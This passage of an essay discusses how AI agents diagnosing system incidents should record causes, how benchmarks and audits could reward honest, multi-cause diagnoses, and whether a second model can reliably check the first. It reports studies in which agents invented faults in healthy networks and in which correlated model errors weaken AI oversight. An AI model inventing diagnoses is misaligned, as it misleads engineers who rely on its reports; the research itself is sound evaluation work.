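Mandelli and Wang demonstrate DACKAR on an invented leak in a cooling-water valve. The hypothesis that the plant inspected the valve too rarely scores 0.456, and the hypothesis that part of the valve wore away scores 0.454. DACKAR does not choose between them and prompts the analyst for more evidence. Mandelli and Wang argue that an arbitrary choice would lead the plant to fix only part of the problem.

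They are right about that, but both hypotheses could be true. The valve may have worn away while the plant went too long without inspecting it, in which case no further evidence should favor one over the other. A record that lists contributing factors separately from rival explanations would avoid this confusion. The tiny gap between their scores also depends on weights that the designers chose. Documents count for 55% of the score for an inspection problem but only 20% for wear, which helped the inspection hypothesis overtake the wear hypothesis. DACKAR produces the same scores every time it runs on the same data, but those scores could still be wrong.

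Enforced coverage could still be valuable for software. If the online shop's list included manual configuration changes, unusual demand and decisions made to save money, the agent's diagnosis that delivery-price ran out of memory would leave all three unaddressed, and somebody would have to ask what had happened on Tuesday. The list would also need an "anything else" category, because the Swedish studies suggest that investigators tend to find the kinds of causes their manuals cover. The valve example is invented, so the benefits of enforced coverage have been argued for but not demonstrated, even for nuclear plants.

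### Tests that reward a good record

Developers tune agents to do well on benchmarks, so a company that wants honest records from its agents needs benchmarks that reward honesty. Most current benchmarks reward an agent for naming one cause every time.

A test that allows several causes can score an agent's whole list of causes. *MATERO-RCA* (2026) does this for industrial failures, using four measures. Suppose the answer key for the shop's outage contains the halved memory limit, the discount code and the repeated requests. An agent lists the memory limit, the repeated requests and the courier, in that order.

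| Measure | Agent's result |
|---|---|
| Is the first answer a true cause? | Yes |
| Do the first three answers include every true cause? | No |
| F1 score, which combines the share of answers that are right with the share of causes found | 0.67 |
| Does the list match the key exactly? | No |

ITBench-AA would give this list zero because it leaves out a cause, whereas the four measures together show that the agent was largely right. But the four measures would still lower an agent's score for naming a true factor that the answer key omits.

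Researchers could solve that problem by building the key from experiments. They would stage an outage with three suspected conditions and test every combination, which takes only eight runs if each combination always produces the same outcome. Any condition whose removal prevents the outage belongs in the key. The runs would also show whether either of two conditions would have been enough without the other. This proposal would work only for conditions that researchers can switch on and off, so it couldn't cover a manager's wish to save money.

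Expert graders can assess contributing factors, but they disagree. Seegers and colleagues used a five-point scale on which a real contributing factor earns three points and the actual defect earns at least four. Of the two Volvo engineers who graded the hypotheses, one accepted at least one of the top three in nine incidents, and the other in only four. A benchmark that relies on such judgements should use several graders and report how often they disagree.

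Tests also need cases in which nothing is wrong. Using such cases, Tseng and colleagues found that agents that diagnosed real faults well also invented faults in healthy networks.

Cases with no answer are rarer. Zhu and Pu tested models on artificial ones, and Zhao and colleagues argue that a benchmark should also reward an agent for identifying what evidence is missing and choosing a safe next step. Suitable cases may already exist. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) screened 542 incidents for a benchmark and kept 348. Among the rejected incidents, 56 lacked evidence and 20 had unplanned multiple faults. Excluding them makes sense when every case needs a clear answer, but researchers could use them in a separate test after checking what evidence they contain.

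On an undecidable case, an agent might earn a point for naming both explanations and a test that would distinguish them, nothing for declining without a reason, and minus one for choosing one explanation. The results should also include how many cases the agent attempted, because a company can't choose sensibly between agents on accuracy alone. An agent that attempts 40 of 100 incidents and gets 36 right is 90% accurate. Another that attempts all 100 and gets 60 right solves more of them, but it also sends engineers after 40 false causes instead of 4.

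Finally, companies should audit closed incidents. Each month, engineers could reinvestigate ten at random without seeing the agent's diagnosis. If 20% of the accepted diagnoses were false and the engineers could recognise the false ones, they would have an 89% chance of finding at least one. They should also revisit some incidents after several months, because Cloudflare recognised its most important weakness only after a second outage.

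For each false diagnosis, the audit should establish whether the agent had the evidence needed to make the right one, as *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* did for OpenRCA. Engineers should then correct the agent's archive so that later diagnoses don't rely on the mistake. Zhao and colleagues would also return an agent to shadow mode if it starts to propose unsupported actions. Google has experts review a sample of incidents, which is close to such an audit, but there is no published evidence that audits make later diagnoses more accurate.

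### Objections

Engineers don't want to read a long record during an outage, so an agent can keep it in the background and show them only a few lines. Senja and colleagues designed ARGUS this way. Its message gives the meaning of the alert and the probable cause, then the main evidence with each source labeled. A section on how complete the evidence is stays collapsed until the engineer opens it. Google also limits its first automated summary of an alert to about two minutes of work.

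Collapsing that section has a risk, since an engineer in a hurry may never learn that the agent couldn't see the cache. Any doubt that could change her next action belongs at the top. For the cache incident, this would be enough:

> The servers are overloaded because of either more traffic or a broken cache, but we don't know which. Adding ten servers will probably help in both cases. Counting users' requests at the load balancer would identify the cause.

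Before a permanent change, the software could require the person overseeing the agent to open the full record. To counter automation bias, Zhao and colleagues suggest making people view the evidence, though someone could still click through without reading it.

Another objection is that a list of factors lets everyone avoid responsibility, but a single cause can do that too if powerful people choose it. The LeadDev article describes an incident in which a database change made applications time out. The evidence pointed to the database within 20 minutes, but the discussion stayed on the network team for another three hours because nobody wanted to challenge a director. A record with linked evidence might have helped the network team. The record should also name a person and a deadline for each repair the company decides to make, which doesn't require blaming that person for the incident.

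LeadDev adds that people find it harder to dispute an agent's evidence than a tired colleague's opinion. This helps only when the agent is right. If an agent blames a team, the team should be able to add evidence against the diagnosis before anyone publishes it. The record already has a place for that evidence.

The hardest objection to using a second model to check the first is that different models often make the same mistakes. This could affect even the Kiro team's approach of comparing models from three companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared mistakes are especially common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve. On one leaderboard cited in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026),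 when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Suppose two models are each right about 70% of the time. Both are right in 55% of incidents, and both make the same mistake in 15%. When they agree, the chance that they are right is 55 / (55 + 15), or about 79%, which is better than 70% but far from proof.

A different model is probably still a better reviewer than a second copy of the same one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* reports a 52% overlap in the problems found by two reviewers using the same model, and a 37 to 46% overlap when the reviewers used different models. A different model may therefore notice more that the first one missed, although this comparison didn't directly measure shared errors.

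It may help even more to give the reviewer different information. Seegers and colleagues let only one of their agents see what the person reporting an incident thought had caused it. In one incident, a truck stopped at a dangerous edge and sometimes drove onto it, and the reporter blamed the speed control. A single agent, used for comparison, had read this theory, and all three of its hypotheses followed it. In the multi-agent system, an agent that hadn't seen the theory found the real fault. The truck had briefly exceeded a speed threshold, which switched off the search for ground where it couldn't drive.

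But the system ranked that hypothesis third, partly because only one agent had reached it and the system favoured explanations that several agents shared. All of the agents used the same model, so their agreement should have counted for less. A reviewer should therefore look for evidence against the leading diagnosis and compare explanations by how many measurements support them rather than how many agents do.
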